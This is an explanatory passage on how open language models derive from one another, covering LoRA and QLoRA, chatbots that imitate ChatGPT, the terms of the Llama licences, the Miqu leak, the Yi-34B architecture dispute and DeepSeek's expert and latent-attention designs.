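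The order in which GPT-4 received the answers also affected its scores. When Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *QLoRA*, Vicuna scored 91.2 percent of ChatGPT's total if ChatGPT's answer came first and 98.7 percent if Vicuna's did. This 7.5-point difference is nearly as large as the gap that LMSYS had measured.

LMSYS released Vicuna's weights and code but kept the training conversations private. It allowed only non-commercial use of the demonstration, citing LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices. In August 2023 LMSYS released a new version based on Llama 2, which Meta had opened to businesses. The switch could remove Meta's ban on commercial use, but it didn't affect OpenAI's terms for text that ChatGPT had written.

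### Fine-tuning and running models on ordinary hardware

The first Alpaca and Vicuna models came from training all of LLaMA's weights, which takes far more memory than running the model. Microsoft researchers had already published a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them. If $W$ is a table of weights and $x$ is the list of numbers the model multiplies by it, the adapted model computes

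$$(W+BA)\,x = Wx + BAx.$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small.

Take one of the attention tables in Larch, the invented model, which measures 4,096 by 4,096. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 of its weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains

$$4096\times 8 + 8\times 4096 = 65{,}536$$

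numbers, which is one for every 256 weights in the table.

The saving comes from restricting which corrections are possible. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so every row of $BA$ is a multiple of $A$. If $B$ contains 1 and 2 and $A$ is (3, 4), the rows of $BA$ are (3, 4) and (6, 8). No choice of $B$ and $A$ would give (3, 4) and (6, 9). At rank 8, each row of the correction is a combination of the eight rows of $A$. Hu and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning rarely needs more freedom than this. They trained 0.3 million numbers for a model with 125 million weights, and it averaged 87.2 on a standard set of language-understanding tests. Earlier researchers had got 86.4 by training all the weights.

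Training starts with $B$ full of zeros, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. The training program keeps extra records only for the numbers it adjusts. For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file developers saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

If Sorrel's developers used rank 8 on all four attention tables in each of Larch's 32 layers, they would train about 8.4 million numbers and could share them in a 17-megabyte file. The file would contain only their own work, and it would be useless to anyone who didn't know which base model to add it to. But they could instead add $BA$ to $W$ and publish the result as an ordinary set of weights. The merged model would run as fast as the original, and they would no longer need to mention Larch. Anyone who suspected the connection could subtract Larch's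 tables from Sorrel's and check whether the differences had the restricted pattern that LoRA produces.

LoRA still requires keeping the base model in memory, and LLaMA-65B takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington developed QLoRA, which stores each of the base model's weights in four bits, allowing only 16 values. Most weights in a trained model are close to zero, so QLoRA puts the 16 values closer together there. It also scales each block of 64 weights separately. QLoRA converts the weights back to higher precision for each calculation and trains only the LoRA tables.

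Ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-65B required more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, or about 12 bytes per weight. QLoRA needed less than 48, which fits on one professional GPU. The team fine-tuned the 33-billion-weight version in under 12 hours on a 24-gigabyte consumer card. The LLaMA models averaged 53.1 percent on MMLU with QLoRA, about the same as the 53.0 percent with LoRA at full precision. To get this quality, the team had to correct all the large tables in each layer, instead of the usual two attention tables.

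Running a finished model takes much less memory than training one, and hobbyists were running LLaMA within days of the leak. They used llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA without a powerful GPU. At four bits per weight, LLaMA-7B takes up about 3.4 gigabytes. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* collects reports from one March weekend of the model running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer, at ten seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A day later, an older phone was producing one token per second.

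Dettmers and colleagues also showed that a developer could make a good chatbot from LLaMA without using OpenAI's text. They trained their chatbot, Guanaco, on about 9,000 examples from Open Assistant, a project in which volunteers wrote the conversations under rules that forbade using GPT models. The largest version scored 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's total on the Vicuna questions, plus or minus 4.4 points. On a bigger set of 953 questions, GPT-4 ranked ChatGPT slightly ahead. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that current chatbot benchmarks, including the Vicuna questions, were not trustworthy enough to establish how good a chatbot was.

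### What the chatbots learned from ChatGPT

A memo by an unnamed Google engineer, leaked in May 2023, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. *We Have No Moat* (Zemlin, 2025) quotes its conclusion that "they are lapping us". If $300 of training on ChatGPT's conversations really produced 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, the engineer was probably right.

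Berkeley researchers tested that idea the same month in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The group had built a similar chatbot called Koala, and LMSYS had thanked three of the researchers for advice on Vicuna, so they were not hostile to the approach. They gathered about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord, a chat service. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on different amounts of this text, up to 150 million tokens.

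At first the results looked as good as Vicuna's. In a blind comparison of answers to 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70 percent of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Then the researchers tried tests with definite right answers, including Natural Questions, which asks for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. They trained a second set of models on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. The scores are percentages.

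| Training after pretraining | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on general conversations made both LLaMA models worse at recalling facts, while the narrow training closed more than half of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT. On tests of general knowledge and coding, starting from a larger base model improved scores, but training on more conversations didn't.

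Gudibande and colleagues measured style to explain why the crowd workers had been so impressed. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA without fine-tuning did the same 13 percent of the time. The imitation model trained on the most text did so 81 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, the imitation model answered a technical question with an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but almost everything it wrote was wrong, which crowd workers who didn't know the subject could easily miss.

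The models also learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did, so they produced less toxic text as the researchers added more conversations. Developers could therefore use OpenAI's outputs to give their models some of the restraint that the senators had found missing in LLaMA.

These results showed that a modest number of general conversations couldn't make up for a weaker base model. They don't rule out transferring ability through distillation, and the success with factual questions is evidence that it can work if the examples cover the right material. The researchers also tried only simple ways of collecting answers and training on them, and they noted that ChatGPT might have been trained on some of the test questions. How much a company can gain from millions of carefully chosen answers became a serious question in later disputes over distillation.

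Alpaca and Vicuna seem to have got most of their knowledge from Meta's pretraining and much of their style of answering from OpenAI's models, so both companies deserve some of the credit. Users noticed the style first, which may be why people compared these models so readily with ChatGPT.

### Llama 2 and its successors' licences

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and allowed businesses to use it. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled that the company's leaders had debated the decision every week. LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued strongly for an open release, and Mark Zuckerberg eventually told them, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

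Lambert, who then worked at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system", though far more open than earlier releases. If a company's products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release, it had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Companies that passed 700 million later did not have to ask, so the clause mostly restricted companies that were already Meta's size.

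In the licence's other restriction, Meta forbade using Llama 2 or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 itself and "derivative works thereof". Developers could fine-tune Llama 2, but they couldn't use its answers to train a model that wasn't derived from it. Alpaca had faced a similar restriction under OpenAI's terms.

Llama 2's licence had no rule about what to call a new model, but Meta added one with Llama 3 in April 2024. Anyone who used Llama 3 to train a model and then distributed it or made it available had to put "Llama 3" "at the beginning of any such AI model name". They also had to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" somewhere prominent, such as a website or the product's documentation. The new licence kept the ban on using Llama to improve other models.

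Three months later, Llama 3.1 brought the biggest change. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024), a lawyer's marked-up comparison of the two licences, shows that Meta struck out the ban and added the word "outputs" to the naming rule. A company could now train any model on Llama's answers, as long as the new model's name began with "Llama".

| Licence | Required credit | Required start of a new model's name | Use of outputs to train other models |
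|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | A notice file with copies | None | Banned, except for Llama 2 and its derivatives |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Notice file and "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Llama 3" | Banned, except for Llama 3 and its derivatives |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Notice file and "Built with Llama" | "Llama", including for models trained on outputs | Allowed |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept the naming rule and the notice file. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* kept the limit of 700 million users but moved the date to the new model's release.

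Meta had given up some control in exchange for publicity. But the naming rule covers outputs as well as weights, so a name that begins with "Llama" doesn't show whether a developer built on Llama's weights or trained on its outputs. By the time Llama 3.1 came out, developers had other strong models to choose from. Alibaba's Qwen, which mostly came with fewer conditions, later overtook Llama as the most common base model.

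### Miqu

Before the naming rules existed, a competitor could build a model from Llama 2 without telling the public. Mistral AI, a French company co-founded by two researchers who had worked on the first LLaMA, did this in 2023. Outsiders found out only because an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the model.

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The files were compressed copies, the largest 48.8 gigabytes. In early tests, the model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and VentureBeat quoted a machine-learning scientist who wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

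Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, answered on X on 31 January, in a post that Dataconomy reproduces. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, he wrote, "we retrained this model from Llama 2" as soon as Mistral had access to its full set of computers.

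Since this is the chief executive's own account, there is little reason to doubt that Mistral used Llama 2's weights. Mensch added that the pretraining finished on the day Mistral 7B came out, about ten weeks after Meta released Llama 2. The word "pretraining" suggests that Mistral continued training on a large body of general text, a much bigger job than the few hours Stanford spent training Alpaca. Mensch didn't say how much text Mistral used, so it's unclear how much of the model's quality came from each company.

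Llama 2's licence allowed this. The retrained model was a derivative of Llama 2, so the ban on improving other models didn't apply, and Mistral didn't have to use Meta's name in public. It did have to include Meta's notice with any copies it gave to customers, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the customers may well have known its origin.

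Mensch seems to have been relaxed about the leak. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral apparently did not plan to have the files removed. The public history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* shows that Mensch instead proposed an edit to the model's page, titled "Might consider attribution". The request was a joke, but Mistral did not publicly credit Llama 2 until three days after the leak. If the company had started from Llama 3 a few months later, Llama 3's licence would have required the name of the customers' model to begin with "Llama 3".

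## Yi-34B: a new model on Llama's architecture

A few months before the Miqu leak, the Beijing start-up 01.AI faced louder complaints, though it had taken less from Meta. The company released Yi-34B on 2 November 2023. Kai-Fu Lee, a well-known investor and technologist, had founded 01.AI earlier that year, and it was already valued at $1 billion. Yi-34B soon topped a leaderboard for open models, and then a user noticed that it used Llama's architecture.

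### Two renamed tensors

Eric Hartford, a researcher at the conversational AI company Convai, posted on Yi-34B's Hugging Face page as ehartford. Hartford thanked the Yi team for an "excellent model" and wrote that it used "exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed".

A tensor here is a named table of weights in the model's file. The two renamed tensors hold the weights for RMSNorm, the rescaling that comes before each attention and feed-forward step. Llama software calls them `input_layernorm` and `post_attention_layernorm`, while 01.AI called them `ln1` and `ln2`. Hartford asked 01.AI to switch to the standard names before many people adopted the model, because developers had already built many tools around those names.

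The names of a model's tables affect which software can load it, but they aren't evidence of where its numbers came from. Suppose Larch, the invented model from earlier, has a table called `input_layernorm` that contains the numbers 0.9, 1.2 and 1.1. If somebody renames the table `ln1`, the numbers stay the same, but a program written for Larch can't load the model properly because it can't find `input_layernorm`. Now suppose Sorrel's developers start from random weights, train for months and call their own table `input_layernorm`. Larch's programs can run Sorrel if the rest of the layout matches, even though none of Sorrel's numbers came from Larch.

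Users worked around the problem without waiting for 01.AI. A small change made ExLlamaV2, a program for running Llama models, work with Yi. In *Yi-34B-Llama / README.md*, chargoddard offered a copy of Yi-34B with the standard names. Ordinary Llama code could load that copy, though its tokenizer still needed 01.AI's code.

### 01.AI's response

Richard Lin, 01.AI's open source director, replied in Hartford's thread on 14 November that the team had renamed parts of the code for training experiments and "kinda dropped the ball" by not changing them back. Lin apologised and promised to restore the Llama names, and Hartford was satisfied.

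The company's other statements were less direct. TechNode reported that 01.AI told Chinese outlets its design was based on the proven structure of GPT. That description applies to almost every language model and leaves out Llama, whose layout Yi shared. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* quotes the company as saying that it changed the names to "fully test" the model and did not intend to hide the source.

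cArlIcon (2023), in *compatible with Llama*, proposed the fix for the smaller Yi-6B on 15 November on 01.AI's behalf, and Lin accepted it six days later. The change renamed two tensors in each of the model's 32 layers. It also deleted 1,028 lines of 01.AI's own model code, since Hugging Face's Llama code could do the same job. 01.AI made the same change to Yi-34B, where the renamed tensors contain 860,160 numbers out of about 34.4 billion, or one in 40,000.

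Some participants in the thread thought the new names would create a legal problem. JosephusCheung argued that Llama 2's licence covered Meta's code as well as its weights, so if people ran Yi with Llama code, Yi was either a derivative of Llama 2 or in breach of the ban on using Llama to improve other models. A Hugging Face employee replied that the company's version of the code, which most people use, was not under Meta's licence.

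After the fix, JosephusCheung asked in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives* whether 01.AI now considered Yi a derivative of Llama. The answer was that 01.AI had "explicitly used the Llama architecture" but that this didn't make Yi a derivative. In its introduction to the models, 01.AI later thanked the Llama community for reducing the work of building from scratch and making it possible to share tools.

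### What 01.AI reported about its training

In March 2024, four months after the dispute, 01.AI published a technical report, *Yi* (2024). It describes both models as pretrained from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese and states that the code "is based on LLaMA's implementation".

The report also lists the changes. Both Yi models use grouped-query attention, a Google method in which several sets of queries share one set of keys, making the model cheaper to run. Meta had used it in the largest Llama 2 but not in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions. 01.AI also made the rotary position embeddings turn more slowly, which helps with long documents. The changes are modest, as 01.AI acknowledges. It expected a standard architecture to do well if the training text was good enough.

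Most of 01.AI's effort therefore went into the training text. It took web pages from Common Crawl and removed those with garbled or repetitive writing. Chinese pages needed extra work because so many contained pornography or gambling, which simple rules often missed. 01.AI trained classifiers to score pages for quality, safety and coherence, then grouped similar pages and discarded the groups that looked poor. It also removed duplicates and then cut back on advertisements. Its new tokenizer had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, twice the size of Llama's.

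01.AI copied Llama's design but still had to do all the computing for the final training run. Pretraining Yi-34B took about 6.4 × 10²³ operations, around a sixth more than LLaMA-65B, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The Yi-34B figure relies on 01.AI's own token count.

Yi-34B's results differ from Llama's in ways that fit this account. In 01.AI's comparison, Yi-34B scored 76.3 percent on MMLU, against 69.7 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, and 81.4 percent on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, against 50.1. But it solved only 23.2 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval, while Llama 2 solved 31.7. 01.AI had deliberately limited the code and mathematics in the training text. Continuing to train Llama 2 on a lot of Chinese text might also raise its Chinese scores considerably, so the pattern is only weak evidence that Yi started from random weights.

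### The New York Times's argument

By then the dispute had reached a much larger audience. On 21 February 2024 the New York Times published an article by Mozur, Liu and Metz (2024), in *China’s Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*, that used Yi as its main example. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Lee presented Yi as an alternative to Meta's LLaMA, but some of Yi's technology came from LLaMA.
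2. 01.AI built on that technology by "training its system with new data to make it more powerful".
3. Yi is typical, because Chinese companies rely "almost entirely on underlying systems from the United States".
4. China is therefore at least a year behind in generative AI and depends on American technology to catch up.

The first premise is true if "technology" means the architecture and the code that implements it. The second is misleading. The makers of Alpaca and Vicuna trained an existing system on new data, so a reader would naturally conclude that 01.AI had also started from Meta's weights. The article reports an emailed reply that contradicts this reading, in which Lee said that Yi was built on LLaMA "like most other A.I. companies" and that 01.AI had trained it from scratch with its own data and algorithms. Both statements can be true if Lee meant LLaMA's architecture, but the article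 doesn't explain the difference between architecture and weights.

Mozur and colleagues support the third premise by quoting Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, who said many Chinese companies used "fine-tuned versions of Western models" because the ones they built from scratch weren't very good. Her account is better evidence of dependence than Yi is. Stanford HAI, a research institute, also found that many Chinese labs initially built on Llama and its architecture. But the article also lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and a start-up linked to Tsinghua University as building models from scratch, which is hard to reconcile with "almost entirely".

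More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers estimated that China was at least a year behind. Their estimate could be right regardless of what 01.AI did, so correcting the account of Yi doesn't refute it.

### EleutherAI's reply

Soon after 01.AI's technical report, EleutherAI published a reply arguing that the journalists had misread Hartford's request, which was about compatibility. EleutherAI had run into the same compatibility problem with many of its own early models and now checks for it before each release. It thought the journalists' mistake was understandable, since the thread is hard to follow without much background.

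EleutherAI mainly argued that Llama 2 hadn't given 01.AI any secrets, since the parts of the architecture were already public. Meta had not released the things that were hard to reproduce, including the training text and the software it used to train from scratch, so 01.AI had to make its own. EleutherAI concluded that Yi was no more built on Llama 2 than on other models, including unreleased ones such as Google's PaLM.

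This answers the second premise well, but the comparison with PaLM goes too far. 01.AI started from Llama's code and used tools that people had written for Llama's weights. It couldn't have done either with PaLM, because Google had described the architecture in a paper but hadn't released the code or weights. EleutherAI also overstates 01.AI's independence when it describes the data pipeline as built from scratch. According to *Yi*, the first step used CCNet, a program by Meta researchers that LLaMA's developers had also used, and the method for removing duplicates followed the work behind Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi.

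### The value of a standard design

Meta had already shown that Llama's combination of publicly known design elements worked at scale, so a later team could adopt it with much less risk.

It's unclear how much 01.AI saved by using Llama's architecture. The company says it experimented extensively with architectures before settling on one close to Llama's, so it presumably learned some of what works from its own tests.

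The compatible tools were probably worth more. By late 2023 developers had written a lot of software for fine-tuning Llama models, compressing them and running them on cheap hardware, and most of it would work immediately with a model that had the same layout and names. EleutherAI concedes that by then it was a disadvantage not to use Llama's architecture and names. Compatibility still took some care. After the fix, a user in cArlIcon's thread found that Yi-34B ran ten times slower on four GPUs, until a reply suggested turning on a faster attention program.

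Meta created only part of this value. Hugging Face wrote the version of the Llama code that most of these tools use, and a notice at the top says it was based on EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX library. Volunteers wrote much of the rest. Meta also gained, because each new model that followed Llama's layout gave developers another reason to support it.

Still, 01.AI got a tested design and a ready-made set of tools, and could have acknowledged them in one sentence. An anonymous entrepreneur in Hangzhou told the South China Morning Post that such an acknowledgment was like citing a research paper. Hartford told the newspaper that sharing code and architectures was normal among open-source developers. These views are compatible, since researchers routinely borrow from one another and still cite their sources.

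### Three separate charges

"Built on Llama" could mean that 01.AI had copied Meta's weights, copied Meta's design, or failed to acknowledge what it used. The evidence for each accusation is different, but the coverage tended to treat them as one.

Nobody in Hartford's thread produced evidence that 01.AI had copied weights, and Yi-34B's dimensions make direct copying unlikely. The table compares the two Yi models with the original LLaMA models closest in size. The figures for Yi-34B match those in *Yi-34B / config.json*, the settings file that software reads when it loads the model.

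| | LLaMA-7B | Yi-6B | LLaMA-33B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each token's list | 4,096 | 4,096 | 6,656 | 7,168 |
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 60 | 60 |
| Sets of queries | 32 | 32 | 52 | 56 |
| Sets of keys | 32 | 4 | 52 | 8 |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |

No Llama model that Meta had released used lists of 7,168 numbers, so 01.AI couldn't have loaded Llama's tables into Yi-34B without reshaping them. Yi-6B is less clear, because many of its tables have the same shape as LLaMA-7B's, and developers can convert a model to use fewer sets of keys. The shapes alone can't show whether Yi-6B started from LLaMA-7B's weights, so researchers would have to compare the weights themselves, as they did in later disputes.

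01.AI copied Llama's design and has said so. This wasn't misconduct by the field's ordinary standards, because Meta had assembled that design from other people's published work in much the same way.

The strongest complaint is about acknowledgement. In late November, after the fix, 01.AI's introduction to the models still described them as trained from scratch and didn't credit Llama's architecture. 01.AI corrected this in later credits and the technical report, but only after public criticism.

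01.AI may also have left out a required copyright notice. *Yi vs llama*, a comparison that an unnamed user uploaded to Diffchecker, sets 01.AI's original model code beside Hugging Face's Llama code. Long passages match, apart from names such as `YiRMSNorm` in place of `LlamaRMSNorm`. Hugging Face's file opens with a copyright notice for EleutherAI and Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who redistributes the code to keep such notices. 01.AI's file, as shown in the comparison, has no notice. If the comparison is accurate, 01.AI's clearest breach was of an obligation to EleutherAI and Hugging Face rather than to Meta. EleutherAI didn't mention the missing notice when it defended 01.AI.

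It's harder to say whether 01.AI meant to hide the connection. The missing notice and the renamed code look bad. But in the model files that cArlIcon corrected, seven of the nine tensors in each layer already had Llama's names. Anyone who knew Llama would have recognised the layout within minutes, so Lin's explanation of carelessness is at least plausible.

01.AI was more open about its later use of another company's models. In March 2025, Lee told Bloomberg that 01.AI's new platform for businesses used models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer (NetEase's *彭博社对话李开复* summarises the interview in Chinese). He compared DeepSeek to the kernel of Windows, the core of the operating system, and 01.AI's product to everything built around it.

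## DeepSeek: from Llama's design to one that others adopted

In January 2024, two months after users noticed Llama's layout in Yi, DeepSeek published a paper on its first general-purpose language models. Its researchers acknowledged that the models' detailed design "largely follows the design of LLaMA". Less than two years later, Mistral, which two of LLaMA's creators had helped found, used DeepSeek's design for its largest model.

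### What the first models took from LLaMA

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its first paper, *DeepSeek LLM*, describes models with 7 billion and 67 billion weights. Both apply RMSNorm before each attention and feed-forward step and use SwiGLU and RoPE. Meta had assembled this combination from other people's research. In the larger model, groups of queries share keys, as in the largest Llama 2 model.

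DeepSeek mostly changed the proportions of Llama's design. Its 67-billion-weight model has 95 layers, compared with 80 in the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. DeepSeek also used a new tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens and changed the training schedule. Meta had reduced the step size along a smooth curve that depended on the planned length of the run. DeepSeek held it constant for most of the run and then cut it twice, so the engineers could resume from the end of the constant stretch if more text became available. They trained both DeepSeek models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, so neither contains Meta's weights.

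By May 2024, when it released DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek had replaced both the feed-forward and attention steps in Llama's layer. In December it released DeepSeek-V3, which used the same two designs at a larger scale. Other developers copied this version.

### Many small experts

A Llama model uses every weight in a layer to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a layer's feed-forward step with several separate ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small calculation that picks a few experts for each token. The model can then have far more weights without more arithmetic per token. The idea goes back to 1991, and Noam Shazeer, who later proposed SwiGLU, co-wrote an influential 2017 paper on it.

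Earlier designs typically had 8 or 16 experts in a layer and used one or two per token. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that this wasted capacity in two ways. With so few experts, each had to handle many unrelated kinds of text. And since almost all text needs some of the same basic knowledge, several experts would learn it separately.

The DeepSeek team dealt with the first problem by cutting each expert into smaller ones and using proportionally more of them. Take a layer with 16 experts, of which the router picks two. It can choose from

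$$\binom{16}{2}=120$$

combinations. If the designers split every expert into four and let the router pick eight, the layer has the same number of weights and does the same amount of arithmetic, but there are

$$\binom{64}{8}=4{,}426{,}165{,}368$$

combinations. For the second problem, the team set aside some experts that process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the basics. Dai and colleagues credit an earlier version of these shared experts to Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022), who had introduced them for engineering reasons.

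In DeepSeek's tests, a model with 2 billion weights matched a model that used GShard, Google's 2020 design, and had 1.5 times the expert weights and computation. A version with 16 billion weights performed about as well as the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 while using about 40 percent as much computation.

DeepSeek-V2 had 160 of these small experts per layer and used six for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 256 and uses eight, plus one shared expert, in all but the first three of its 61 layers. Each expert $i$ has a learned list of numbers $e_i$. For a token whose list is $u$, the router computes a score

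$$s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u\cdot e_i}},$$

keeps the eight highest and divides each by their total. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs in those proportions. If it used only two experts and they scored 0.6 and 0.2, their outputs would count for 75 and 25 percent.

Almost all of V3's weights are in the experts. Each expert has three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, or 44 million in total. The 257 experts in each of 58 layers hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or about 23 billion weights, and the rest of the model brings the total to 37 billion.

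Routers tend to keep choosing the same few experts, leaving the others untrained. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bonus that affects only whether the router selects it. After every training step, the program raises the bonus by 0.001 for underused experts and lowers it by 0.001 for overused ones. In a trial with a 229-billion-weight model, switching from the penalty to the bonus raised the GSM8k score from 70.7 to 74.5 percent, though the MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

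### How latent attention saves memory

DeepSeek's other change concerns the memory a model needs while it generates text. Each token has a key, which helps determine how much attention the token gets, and a value, a list of numbers that the model mixes into the result in proportion to that attention. The model does this many times in parallel, and each parallel copy, called a head, has its own queries.

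Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read it again to generate the next one. In long conversations it can take up more memory than anything else except the weights.

Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every head. With $h$ heads and $d$ numbers in each key and value, that is $2hd$ numbers per token in each layer. Grouped-query attention, which Yi and the largest Llama 2 use, reduces this by making several heads share one key and one value. In the extreme case, all heads share a single pair, but *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) notes that this lowers quality somewhat and can make training less stable.

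Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2, stores a compressed list from which every head can recover its own key and value. In V3, a token arrives at the attention step as a list $h$ of 7,168 numbers. The model multiplies it by a table to get a list $c$ of only 512, and each head $i$ has two further tables that expand $c$ again:

$$c=W^{D}h,\qquad k_i=W_i^{K}c,\qquad v_i=W_i^{V}c.$$

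Only $c$ goes into the cache. LoRA also replaces one large table with the product of two narrow ones, but it applies this restriction only to a correction to a finished model, while DeepSeek trains its model with the restriction from the start.

The model can avoid the slow step of expanding $c$ for every earlier token. Suppose $c$ is (2, 3) and a head's table turns it into the key (2, 3, 5), whose last number is the sum of the other two. With a query of (1, 1, 1), the sum of products is 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. The software can instead apply the table to the query, which gives (2, 2), and multiply that by $c$ to get 4 + 6 = 10 without computing the key.

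RoPE would break this shortcut because it rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so one conversion of the query would no longer work for every earlier token. DeepSeek therefore encodes position in a separate list of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. The cache holds 512 + 64 numbers per token in each layer.

The table gives the memory at two bytes per number, with figures from *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). The last column multiplies these figures by V3's 61 layers and by 131,072 tokens, about the longest text V3 accepts.

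| Type of attention | Numbers per token and layer | Bytes per token and layer | Full-length text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with V3's 128 heads of 128 numbers | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 65,536 | 524 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 keys and values, as in Llama 3 70B | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 4,096 | 33 GB |
| Latent, as in V3 | 512 + 64 = 576 | 1,152 | 9.2 GB |

Latent attention uses about 3.6 times less memory than grouped-query attention. This is a better measure of what DeepSeek gained than the 57-fold saving over ordinary attention, which few developers of a large model in 2024 would have chosen.

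DeepSeek announced that V2 had cut the cache by 93.3 percent compared with its older 67-billion-weight model. This figure, the company's best known, reflects two changes. V2 stores 34,560 numbers per token (576 in each of 60 layers) and the older model stores 194,560 (2,048 in each of 95), so V2 stores 82 percent fewer. The rest of the reduction came from storing each number in about six bits instead of sixteen, which a developer could do with any kind of attention.

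V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and did better than the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on most of DeepSeek's tests, including MMLU, where it scored 87.1 percent to Llama's 84.4. V3 used about an eleventh as many weights for each token.

### Kimi K2 and K2.5

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) states that the architecture "follows a similar design to DeepSeek-V3" and lists the differences in a table. Moonshot kept the 61 layers, the lists of 7,168 numbers, the size of each expert, the single shared expert and latent attention. It raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384, still using eight at a time, and halved the number of attention heads to 64.

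Moonshot gives experimental reasons for both changes. In small models that used a fixed amount of computation per token, having more experts to choose from consistently lowered the loss. A model that used one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach the same loss as one that used one in 48, the ratio in K2. Doubling the number of attention heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent, but it increased the computation needed to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83 percent. This mattered because Moonshot wanted K2 to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, which involves processing long texts.

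Borrowing latent attention also caused a problem. Moonshot trained K2 with Muon, a newer method of working out how to adjust the weights. In a trial run, the attention scores grew past 1,000, which tends to make training unstable. The usual remedy is to rescale every key, but with latent attention the software never computes the full keys when the model is running. Moonshot's engineers instead devised a method that shrinks the weights that produce a head's queries and keys whenever that head's largest score passes 100. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss.

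K2 uses DeepSeek's layout but not its weights. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, is built on K2's weights. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot took a version of K2 from near the end of pretraining and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, roughly as many as it had already been trained on. The part that processes images started from the weights of SigLIP, a Google model. Cursor later built Composer 2 on K2.5, so Composer 2 inherits Moonshot's weights and, through them, DeepSeek's layout.

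Two further releases, K2.6 and K2.7-Code, have the same architecture as K2.5. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls the part of these models that handles text "DeepSeek-style".

### Mistral Large 3 and GLM-5

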